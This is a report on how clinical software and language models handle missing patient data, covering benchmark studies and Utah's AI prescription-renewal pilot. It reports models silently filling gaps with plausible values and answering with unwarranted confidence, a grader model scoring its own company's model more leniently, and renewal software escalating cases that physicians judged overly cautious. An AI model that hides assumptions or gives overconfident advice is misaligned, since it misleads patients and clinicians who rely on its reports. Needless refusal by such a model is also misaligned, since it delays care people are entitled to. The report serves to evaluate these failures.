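Weavil and colleagues give a stronger warning about small groups in their study of bodily stress and hospital admissions. The separate models lost their advantage when tested on patients left out of the training. The AUROC of the more flexible ones fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Their calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.04 to −0.01, so higher predicted risks no longer went with more admissions.

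Using data from more patients to develop the system would help. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 scenarios in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* and found that missing values sometimes doubled the number of patients a developer needs. As a rough correction, they divide the usual minimum by the share of patients with complete records. A study that would normally need 897 patients would need about 1,500 if 40% of them had a missing value.

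Weavil and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They calculated the stress index twice, first counting every missing measure as healthy and then as unhealthy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median patient scored 0.2 the first way and 0.7 the second. The method did not improve their predictions, but it could be useful at the bedside. If the decision is the same at both extremes, the missing values don't matter, and if it changes, the software can identify which values to look for.

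### Recovering the value from the rest of the record

Sometimes the missing fact is elsewhere in the record. The woman with the sore knee once had a bleeding ulcer, which might appear in a visit note but not on her list of diagnoses. A language model could search her notes, find the ulcer and report it to the program that checks her prescriptions. It should also supply the sentence it relied on, with the date and author, so that someone can verify the result. Even then, it could report a suspected condition that later tests ruled out, or an error that doctors have copied from note to note.

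*On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues, 2025) tested a more cautious use of a language model, in which the model had no access to patients' records. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested search terms, and an ordinary program looked for them in the descriptions of patients' diagnosis codes. If a patient had no result for long-term blood sugar but had a code for diabetes, the program counted the missing result as unhealthy.

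Clinicians had already drawn up 20 search terms, and trained reviewers had spent about 100 hours checking the charts of 100 patients by hand. Those patients had 413 missing values among them.

| Method | Missing values recovered |
|---|---|
| Reviewers reading the charts | 45 |
| Clinicians' own search terms | 51 |
| Language model without examples | 3 |
| Language model given the clinicians' terms as examples | 55 |
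| The same, after clinicians removed unsuitable matches | 45 |

The language model was nearly useless without the clinicians' examples, although it proposed 656 terms. With the examples, it produced the most matches, but some were wrong. For example, the term "infection", meant to stand for a high level of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), also matched minor infections that the reviewers had considered irrelevant. Clinicians rejected 32 of the 275 codes that the longer list matched.

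The program's final total equals the reviewers' total partly by coincidence. The program filled in 28 missing C-reactive protein results where the reviewers had filled in 10, but the reviewers found other values that it missed. Across all 1,000 patients in the study, the program recovered 531 of 4,009 missing values (13%).

The method can fill a gap only with "unhealthy", so it makes patients look sicker on average. That may be acceptable in research on overall stress. But for a dose decision, a diabetes code is a poor substitute for a blood sugar result, because it doesn't give the level, which treatment may be controlling well. Lotspeich and colleagues leave searching free-text notes for future work.

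### Asking the patient

The patient often knows what the record lacks. Software can ask whether she still takes a blood thinner, whether a painkiller has ever made her bleed and where else she has had treatment. When Zink and colleagues added patients' own answers to a diabetes model, it identified more cases among people who had trouble paying for care, so a few questions can improve predictions for people with sparse records.

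A good question is specific and offers "I don't know" as an answer. If the software stores "I don't know" or a skipped question as "no", it creates a false entry that looks like a fact. Each answer also needs a date, like any other entry.

Patients can't supply every missing value. Few people know their potassium level, an unconscious patient can't list her medicines, and some people will hide a drinking problem. The answers patients do give can also make a model that uses missing-value indicators less reliable. If nobody asked the patients in the training data about ulcers, an ulcer recorded in that data was probably serious. Once the clinic starts asking everyone, recorded ulcers will include mild ones from decades ago, and the developer will need to check the model again.

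### Why an average guarantee can fail the patients with the most gaps

If none of this works, the system can abstain, which means passing the case to a person or holding it until more information arrives. To abstain in the right cases, it needs a reliable measure of how uncertain each prediction is. One popular method is conformal prediction:

1. The developer sets aside patients who played no part in training and whose outcomes are known.
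2. For each of them, the developer measures how far the prediction was from what happened.
3. The developer finds the limit that about 90% of these errors stay below.
4. For a new patient, the software lists every outcome that would keep the error within that limit.

The list of possible answers is an interval when the software predicts a number, such as blood pressure. If it predicts whether the patient will survive, the list may contain both yes and no, which is a good reason for the software to pass the case on.

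The method guarantees that the list will contain the true outcome for at least 90% of patients, provided that new patients resemble those set aside. This rate is an average across all patients, so it can be lower for some groups. Suppose 900 patients have full records and the list is right for 93% of them, while 100 have large gaps and the list is right for 63%. That makes 837 and 63 correct lists, or exactly 90% overall, so the software meets its target even though the list is wrong for 37 of the 100 patients with large gaps.

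Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, show why this happens. In a simple linear model with one missing value, a 90% interval needs a width of

2 × 1.645 × √(β²s² + σ²),

where σ is the ordinary scatter in the outcome, s is the uncertainty about the missing value and β is how strongly that value affects the outcome. With σ = 1, s = 1 and β = 2, the interval has to be about 2.2 times as wide as for a complete record. If the software used the narrow interval anyway, it would contain the true outcome only about 54% of the time. In their simulations, coverage was worst when the most important value was missing, and it fell further when other values were missing too.

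Zaffran and colleagues argue that it is unfair to give a patient a less reliable interval because their data are missing through bad luck. They delete the values that the patient lacks from the records of the patients who were set aside, then recalculate the limit. For a patient with no potassium level, the limit is therefore based on how wrong the model is without potassium. The proof requires the values to be missing completely at random, but *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to values missing for any reason.

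The large number of patterns is a problem here too, because very few patients may share any one pattern (*Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, 2025). According to *Beyond Imputation* (2026), a guarantee for every pattern can also make the intervals too wide to be useful. For example, an interval that runs from "perfectly well" to "dying" may be correct but doesn't help anyone make a decision.

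A simpler approach is to group patients by whether a particular measurement is missing. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on predictions of death in intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals and 58,879 patients from six units of another hospital. It compared a single limit for everyone with separate limits for patients with and without the measurement. In all six combinations of dataset and model, separate limits brought the worse-served group closer to the 90% target, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

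That is a modest gain, and dividing patients into three groups by predicted risk worked better in five of the six combinations. When the researchers looked at each of the 82 hospitals separately, the gain shrank for all three models and became a loss for one. In the pooled figures, overconfidence at some hospitals had cancelled out excessive caution at others. A hospital that plans to use such intervals should test them on its own patients and check the results separately for those with the most missing data.

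### A rule for acting or deferring

Reliable intervals still don't settle whether to act, because that also depends on the harm at stake. Suppose the woman with the sore knee asks an automated service to renew a prescription painkiller of the same type as ibuprofen, and the service can see only one hospital's records. Three numbers matter:

- q is the chance that a record the service can't see holds a reason not to renew, such as her ulcer.
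- H is the harm of renewing when there is such a reason.
- D is the harm of deferring, such as several days of knee pain.

The expected harm of acting is q × H, so the service should act only if q × H is below D. Let H be 100 and D be 0.5, which makes a serious bleed 200 times as bad as the delay. If q is 1%, the expected harm of acting is 1, which is more than 0.5, so the service should defer. If q is 0.2%, the expected harm is 0.2 and it should act. The break-even value of q is D ÷ H, which is 0.5% here.

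The rule assumes that whoever takes over the case will find the reason if there is one. A clinician who works from the same incomplete list probably won't, so deferring protects the patient only if she asks questions or looks somewhere new. If she would find the reason only 40% of the time, deferring at q = 1% prevents an expected harm of 0.4, which is less than the burden of 0.5 from deferring, so it is no longer worthwhile.

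Often the service can fetch the other hospital's record instead. Suppose fetching it adds 0.05 to the expected harm, including the effect of a few minutes' delay, and reveals nine out of ten reasons not to renew. If the search finds nothing, the service renews the prescription. The total expected harm is then 0.05 + 0.1 × q × H.

| q | Act now | Defer | Fetch, then decide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
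| 1% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Fetch |
| 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.07 | Fetch |
| 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.052 | Act now |

If the system can easily search for the missing value, both earlier answers change. Acting immediately is now best only when q is below about 0.06%, and deferring is best only when q is high or the other record is unavailable. This is a strong reason to fund connections between hospitals before better imputation.

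The hardest number to estimate is q, because it concerns records that the service hasn't seen. Comparisons with insurance claims, such as Kane and colleagues' haemophilia study, can show how often medicines are missing from a record, but most of those medicines would be no reason to refuse a painkiller. To estimate q, a service would have to take a random sample of its cases, collect every available record and count how often the extra records would have changed the decision. If they would have changed none of 600 decisions, the service could be about 95% confident that q was below 0.5%. To show with the same confidence that q was below 0.2%, it would need about 1,500 cases with no changes.

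An average also hides differences between patients. Someone who has used one clinic all her life has a lower q than someone who has used five, even if their files look equally full. A service that earns money from each renewal has an incentive to assume that q is low, so someone else should check the estimate. Limiting H is easier. Utah does this by allowing its renewal software to handle only the drugs on a set list.

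### Minimum data and coverage notices

A clinic can turn part of the rule into a checklist. For a blood-pressure drug that affects the kidneys, the software might need a kidney test and a potassium level from the past year, a list of allergies, and the patient's confirmation that she still takes the drug. If an item is missing, the software fetches it, requests it or defers.

A list of minimum required data is useful because clinicians can read it and argue about it. It also makes Tsvetanova and colleagues' advice simplest to follow, because the model never has to handle a missing value in use. But a checklist only detects whether an entry exists, so an outdated entry for a blood thinner would pass. It should reject an empty allergy field but accept "no known allergies" with a recent date. Strict requirements can also leave the software with few patients to assess. If the kidney app had required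 a test result, it would have had to skip 900 of its 1,000 patients.

The software should also show which records it searched. For the woman with the sore knee, a coverage notice might list one hospital's coded entries from March 2019 to last week, and state that the search excluded visit notes, pharmacies and other hospitals. "No ulcer found in these records" is a much weaker claim than "no history of ulcers", and she is well placed to notice that the list omits the hospital that treated her ulcer. The notice should give the dates each source covers, because records from a connection that failed in June may still look complete in December.

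Published tests of such notices are hard to find, and people often click past warnings. A notice will probably work better if it ends with a question, such as whether the patient has had treatment elsewhere. The service also shouldn't use the notice to shift blame to the patient. If it has decided that one hospital's records are enough to renew a painkiller, it remains responsible for that decision.

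### Patients with thin records

The most serious objection to abstention is that it makes people with sparse records wait longer. A patient with a full record gets her prescription renewed in minutes, while a patient who has seldom been able to see a doctor must wait for one.

Automating the decision anyway would not treat the second patient equally, because her record is more likely to omit a reason not to act. She would get a fast answer with a higher chance of harm. But waiting can harm her too, and the harm may be considerable if she runs out of a blood-pressure drug. The rule can include this harm in D. Suppose q is 1% and H is 100 for two patients. One can see a doctor tomorrow, so D is 0.5 and the software defers. The other would have to wait six weeks, so D is 2 and the software acts. The calculation is correct, but the second of these patients faces a risk that the first avoids,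 only because her access to care is worse.

When the software defers a case to a clinician, the clinic can shorten the patient's wait. It could have a pharmacist phone the patient the same day, request the missing records itself, and supply a few days' tablets if stopping the medicine suddenly would be dangerous. If automation saves clinicians time on simple cases, as its advocates expect, they can spend some of that time on deferred ones. The clinic should also track how often the software defers and how long patients then wait, separately for people with complete and incomplete records. If those with incomplete records wait much longer, the clinic should assign more staff to deferred cases before letting the software decide more of them alone.

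## Whether language models notice what a record leaves out

A prediction model has a fixed list of inputs, so software can flag a missing potassium level. A language model receives text, which has no empty field to show that nobody mentioned ulcers. Before it recommends ibuprofen, the model has to infer that ulcers matter and that nothing in its input rules one out.

### How a language model reads a record

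A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and a long medical record may not fit. Software therefore usually selects part of the record. When the woman with the sore knee asks about ibuprofen, the software might search for her medicines, allergies and kidney tests and add those entries to her question in the model's input. The model then answers from that input and the general medical knowledge it gained in training.

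A patient's past ulcer could be absent from the input because the search missed the visit note that mentions it, or because she never linked her records from the hospital that treated it. In both cases, the model receives the same text as it would for a patient who had never had an ulcer. Some products let the model run more searches, which could find the note but not the unlinked hospital records.

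To answer safely, a model must therefore find what the record contains, notice when something important is absent, and then ask for it or decline to answer. Noticing is probably the hardest of these to test, because nothing in the question shows that a fact is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contrasts missing facts with ambiguity. If a patient asks whether "my level" is normal, the model can detect from the wording that the level is unspecified. But "Can I take ibuprofen?" is clear, and the model can answer it by assuming, without saying so, that she has never had an ulcer.

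### Finding what is in the record

*FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) tested how well models find facts in the FHIR records of 100 real hospital patients, with questions such as when a patient last received a certain kind of prescription. In one method, the model picked out the relevant resources and read them; in the other, it wrote a query in FHIRPath, a language for extracting values from FHIR records, for an ordinary program to run.

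GPT-4.1 mini had the best score, 42%, when it read the resources. OpenAI's o4-mini needed an average of about 630,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per question to read them, and it failed on 36% of the questions in clinicians' wording because the material exceeded its context window. When it used queries instead, it needed about 1,600 tokens and failed outright on 9%, but it answered 35% correctly.

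All the models in this test were small ones from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do much better. Extra training raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with queries from 27% to 79% on new wordings of familiar questions, but the trained models got worse at handling types of entry that were missing from the training examples.

In one of the errors, a failed search could have been mistaken for a gap in the record. A model was asked for a patient's last care unit and searched for dates in a type of entry that doesn't contain any. The query ran without an error message and returned an empty list, but the patient had been in a cardiac intensive care unit. A chatbot that reported this empty list as "no intensive care on record" would have been wrong, even though it had access to the correct answer.

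Frew and colleagues generated their questions from the contents of each patient's record to make sure the questions had answers. A model could therefore score well without detecting that anything was missing from the record.

### Noticing that something is missing

Some missing values can't change a decision. Doctors use the CHADS2 score to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so is at high risk whatever the other items are. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are missing, could have anything from one point to four. Weavil and colleagues used the same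 logic for their stress index, calculating it first with every missing value set to healthy and then with every missing value set to unhealthy.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 94 short cases based on 16 such scores, using only the scores each model could explain correctly. The models were almost always right when the information was complete. When the missing items could change the result, GPT-5.2 recognised this in 11% of cases if asked just for a verdict and in 57% if told to reason step by step. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 57% and 60%.

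The researchers examined 125 wrong answers that came with written reasoning. In 102 of them, the model had filled in plausible values for the missing items and then calculated the score as if those values were in the record. Telling the models to choose "unable to determine" when unsure helped with this, but some then chose it for cases they could have decided. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on decidable cases with missing items fell from 81% to 62%.

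More reasoning seems to help a great deal. In *When to Stop Asking* (2026), Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues showed newer models pairs of cases that both had gaps and asked them to pick the only one with enough information for a verdict. GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in 34% of pairs without reasoning and in 2% at its highest reasoning setting.

The researchers then added one relevant fact to the undecidable case, chosen so that the case remained undecidable. Every model made more mistakes, even with reasoning switched on:

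| Model, with reasoning | Errors before | Errors after adding the fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.0% | 29.2% |

GPT-5.5's increase is small enough to be due to chance. The other models seem to have treated the amount of relevant information as a sign that they had enough. That is worrying in software that reads health records, because connecting a hospital adds dozens of relevant facts and may still leave out the one that matters. The test was also easier than real use in one respect. The models had the scoring rules and the information that exactly one case in each pair was decidable, but a chatbot answering a question about ibuprofen isn't given a list of the facts it needs.

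A model also needs information about whether a list is complete before it can treat a missing entry as a "no". *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested three models on this distinction. By default, all three were more likely to answer "no" when the evidence was incomplete than to leave the question open when it was complete. Explicit rules made them more accurate, but the results still varied with the model and the prompt. A notice of which hospitals a search covered should therefore go to the model as well as the patient, though the model may not use it reliably.

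### Medication reviews on NHS records

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), Normand, Borsi and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on real patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside in England. OpenAI released this language model in August 2025 for others to run on their own computers. The model received each patient's coded entries, but no free-text notes and only part of the hospital record. A clinician checked its output for 277 patients, a sample chosen to include many complicated cases.

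The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model flagged all of them. It also flagged 12 of the other 71. But it got everything right, including the remedy, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures, only 25 of which were factual errors, such as a mistake about what a drug contains. In 42 patients, the model acted when it should first have gathered information. It detected that one patient was taking methotrexate with a painkiller of the same type as ibuprofen, which can be dangerous, and recommended withholding the methotrexate. It did not take into account that stopping the drug could bring back a serious disease, or that a specialist should decide.

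The most familiar failure involved an 80-year-old woman with heart disease and frailty. She had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. The clinician considered this inappropriate for her. Whoever stopped the drugs may have written the reason in her notes, but the model did not have access to them.

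The study's design explains some of this overconfidence. The prompt required specific actions, and a referral to a specialist did not count as an intervention on its own. The model also had only one attempt and could not request more information. A hospital could change both conditions fairly easily, and Normand and colleagues recommend letting such systems ask for more data.

Other choices probably made the results look better than they should. The researchers dropped 23 of the original 300 patients because of problems with the data, and those patients may have had some of the records with the worst gaps. The clinician also saw the model's conclusions while judging them, and worked from the same coded entries as the model. If a hospital had stopped a drug and the GP's record didn't show it, neither the model nor the clinician would have had that information.

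A clinician judged that, if somebody had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm, because the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately without accounting for the fact that the patient took it to control their heart rate.

### NOHARM and advice that leaves things out

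A widely cited but easily misread figure on omissions by medical AI comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The researchers based 100 cases on questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and added 1,000 variants. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. In the latest version of the study, the researchers compared these ratings with the advice of 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools.

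The advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

In NOHARM, an omission is a recommendation that the system failed to make, rather than a fact missing from the patient's record. The two can overlap, because recommending a blood test is a way of asking for missing information. But the researchers added details to cases that were too sparse to interpret, so NOHARM provides little evidence about how models handle incomplete records. The automatic grader also often counted an action as omitted if the system had implied it without stating it.

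Physicians also chose changes to each case that should not have affected the advice, such as additional medical history. All the systems did worse on the changed cases. A connected record contains plenty of history that has no bearing on a complaint like a sore knee, so giving a model more of it can make its advice worse as well as better.

### Asking, declining or answering anyway

Researchers often remove the right answer from a multiple-choice question and test whether a model will choose to abstain. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues report in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) that leading models rarely abstained even when the question was hidden. Machcha, Yerra and Gupta found in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) that an explicit option to abstain helped more than a larger model or a more elaborate prompt. Designers of medical software can easily add such an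 option. But these results may not carry over to patients, because a model may have learned from exams that one of the choices is always right, and patients don't supply a list of choices.

Conversations are a better test of whether models notice missing information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on 861 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. When a question lacked context that physicians considered necessary but contained no obvious sign of danger, the models gave inappropriately specific answers 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of the time. When a question lacked context but seemed urgent, the rate was 5% to 36%.

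The ibuprofen question belongs in the low-risk group because a sore knee does not sound dangerous. In one of the study's examples, a patient described recurring hand tremors, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice before suggesting follow-up care. The high percentages suggest that models respond more to alarming words than to missing facts. They do not mean that nearly all the answers would have hurt someone, since some readers might find an answer like Grok 3's useful.

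Prompting the models to ask, abstain or escalate when appropriate lowered the rate of such answers across all 861 questions by 4 to 8 percentage points, without making the models noticeably more hesitant on questions that contained enough information. Three of the five models, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also have successors.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted facts more directly. He took 50 HealthBench conversations, cut off the second half of the user's last message, and checked whether four models acknowledged the gap, asked about it or gave a confident answer anyway. AI models also graded the answers, and the choice of grader made a considerable difference:

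| Model | Overconfident answers, graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by the three other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it graded itself and near last when others graded it. All the AI graders may have been too lenient. On a sample of 50 answers, they accepted between 66% and 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%.

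The deletions were crude, however. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that a model could still have answered 14 of them safely. He also found that 24 broke off mid-word, which strongly hints that something is missing. A gap in a health record gives no such hint, so models might do worse with records than with these messages.

A model that notices a gap should ask a helpful question. *MedClarify* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B diagnosed patients less accurately when one type of information was hidden, and it presents an AI agent designed to ask such questions. Yang and Wu (*Decide, Ask, or Defer*, 2026) tested how three newer models choose between diagnosing a patient, asking for one more fact and passing the case to a clinician. They used 50 invented patients and revealed a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the facts about each, without telling the models how much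 was hidden.

The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 requested more information in half of the cases even when all the facts had been revealed. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases whether it had three-quarters of the facts or all of them. GPT-5.6 Terra passed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did. Such large differences on identical facts suggest that a model's general tendency to request more information influences its choice of action as much as the gaps in the case do.

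Requesting facts did not make Qwen's diagnoses more reliable. Yang and Wu compared the facts Qwen requested with facts picked at random. Qwen diagnosed 68% of patients after receiving the fact it had requested and 57% after receiving a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. Of those diagnoses, 65% were correct with the requested fact and 67% with the random one. A patient might well trust a chatbot more because it asked her a question, even if her answer didn't improve its advice.

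These results come from synthetic cases, and the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning turned off. Reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.5's errors in the paired cases, so the results probably understate what GPT-5.6 Terra can do.

### When people describe their own symptoms

In most of these tests, researchers decided which facts to leave out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) left that choice to the participants in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a trial led from the University of Oxford. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

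When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group without the models. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information. Missing facts were only part of the problem, because participants also overlooked correct suggestions from the models.

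The models in the trial date from 2024, and the participants acted out a scenario instead of describing their own pain. A connected record could supply some of the facts that people forget to type, such as an old diagnosis, but it would not include pain that began that morning.

An early test of ChatGPT Health, as OpenAI then called the product, also relied on typed descriptions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

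The patients were invented, so the researchers had no real medical records to connect. The test shows how the chatbot judged urgency from a description, but not whether a record would have helped. A record that listed diabetes might have made ketoacidosis easier to recognise, while one that omitted the diagnosis might have made the chatbot more confident that the patient could wait.

### OpenAI's reported gains

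In its July announcement, OpenAI reported "meaningful gains" by GPT-5.5 Instant, its model for free users, in asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. It described GPT-5.6 Sol, for paying users, as its strongest model for health. Every GPT-5.6 model also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder set of health tasks. But the announcement included no figure for how often either model asks a question when it needs to.

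The independent results partly support OpenAI. When GPT-5.5 has time to reason, it can identify which of two short cases is decidable almost perfectly. But other companies' models rated its answers to 30% of the shortened messages as overconfident, even though it was using a high reasoning setting there too. Neither study tested GPT-5.5 Instant, which is built for quick replies and may do less reasoning.

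Published tests of this kind on models released since September 2026 are hard to find. Models improve quickly, so the error rates above may be out of date. Still, enough models have filled gaps with plausible assumptions, in enough types of test, that developers should have to show that their current models don't. They could do this by removing a known ulcer from a set of connected records and counting how often the chatbot asks about ulcers before it recommends ibuprofen.

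### Whether health conversations train the models

In July, OpenAI promised not to train its models on connected records or the conversations that use them. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, limits that promise to the data that ChatGPT receives from hospitals, Apple Health and other connected accounts. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to those data, and content derived from them, to improve its models.

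If a patient asks ChatGPT about her potassium level and the answer includes the result, that result becomes part of the conversation. Users who don't want OpenAI to train on such conversations can turn off model improvement under "Data Controls" in ChatGPT's settings.

These conversations could help future models notice gaps, because patients sometimes correct an outdated medicine list or mention an illness missing from the record. But a model can learn from them only about gaps that patients notice, and a patient who doesn't know that a test result failed to arrive won't mention it.

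## Renewing prescriptions by AI from a pharmacy history in Utah

Researchers have mostly tested language models on invented or shortened cases, where nobody's treatment depended on the answer. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used a system built on a language model to judge whether real patients in Utah should have their prescriptions renewed. The company also runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The renewal system can work without the patient's health record, using her answers to questions and a dispensing history, which lists the medicines pharmacies have supplied to her but not the clinical reasons for them.

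Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians authorise a renewal, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a trial. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of this trial. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically let AI programs handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

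### One renewal, step by step

Under the agreement, a renewal goes as follows:

1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside service verifies her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
3. The system requests her dispensing history from Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data between pharmacies and clinics. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.
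4. It asks her what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, recent illness, other medicines and supplements, and any blood tests the drug calls for.
5. It checks for dangerous combinations of drugs and applies clinical guidelines.
6. It approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the case to a physician.

The system can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient may ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist learns that an AI system produced the renewal and can query it. Medical Economics (2026) puts the fee at $4.

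This design handles the outdated blood thinner from the earlier example fairly well. The woman with the sore knee has stopped taking it, so she has no reason to request a renewal, and the old entry can do little harm beyond causing errors in the check for drug interactions.

The bleeding ulcer is a harder case. She might ask for more prescription-strength ibuprofen, which is on the list of permitted drugs, and have a genuine bottle and a pharmacy history of regular refills. That history can't include the ulcer, though a past course of stomach medicine might suggest it. The system depends on her to mention it, and the agreement's questions are mostly about changes, such as new side effects, sensitivities and medical events. That makes sense if the doctor who first prescribed the ibuprofen knew her medical history. If he didn't, she could truthfully report that nothing was new and get another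 90 days' supply.

The renewal may also leave a gap in her other records. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic sends refill data to Surescripts but does not tell the patient's doctor. The agreement requires the company to log every decision but exempts the AI system from the rule that telehealth providers must create a medical record and give the patient access to it. If she told the system in June that her stomach had been hurting, her doctor might never find out.

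### Three phases of physician review

Doctronic is supposed to earn its independence gradually. The agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Patients covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

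Other accounts describe the phases differently. According to Medical Economics, the company said in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would mean many more checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published about seven months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic will check only a 10% sample in phase two, which would be far fewer. The state may have agreed to changes, since the agreement lets its AI office amend the plan in writing.

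The move from phase one to phase two matters most for safety. In phase one, a physician who spots a mistake can stop the prescription, but in phase two the patient may already have the tablets by the time a physician spots it.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory work. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a confirmatory laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare adds that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

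Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Put together, the percentages give roughly this picture:

| What happened | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician approved | 2 |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 19 |
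| AI escalated and the physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the second physician seems to have reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated. The second review could therefore add approvals but not remove any. A second physician who also reviewed the 91% that the first had approved would probably have objected to some of them. If both physicians had been required to agree, the figure could not have exceeded 91%.

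Neither account gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so under the agreement it had covered at most 250 patients. If each patient had made one request, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals, and about five of those would have had neither physician's approval. Even if the reviewers had found no dangerous errors in 180 renewals, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as one in 60. The number of requests could well be higher, because patients often came back to renew a second or third drug, and higher still if the company was counting by drug class.

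The other safety data are reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot's progress, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed and rated the risk in each as none, minor, or minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the state concluded that typical users were unlikely to come to harm.

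Doctronic and the state differ somewhat on what to do about the system's excess caution. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the state welcomes caution in a new system and says of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen". The state has good reason to wait, because although nine needless escalations in 100 requests take up some physician time, loosening the system to avoid them could lead it to approve some of the 19 requests that physicians thought needed escalation.

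### What the reviewers could not see

The physicians who produced these figures worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. Replacing them with outsiders would remove that conflict of interest, but the reviewers would still be judging each renewal from the information the AI system had gathered.

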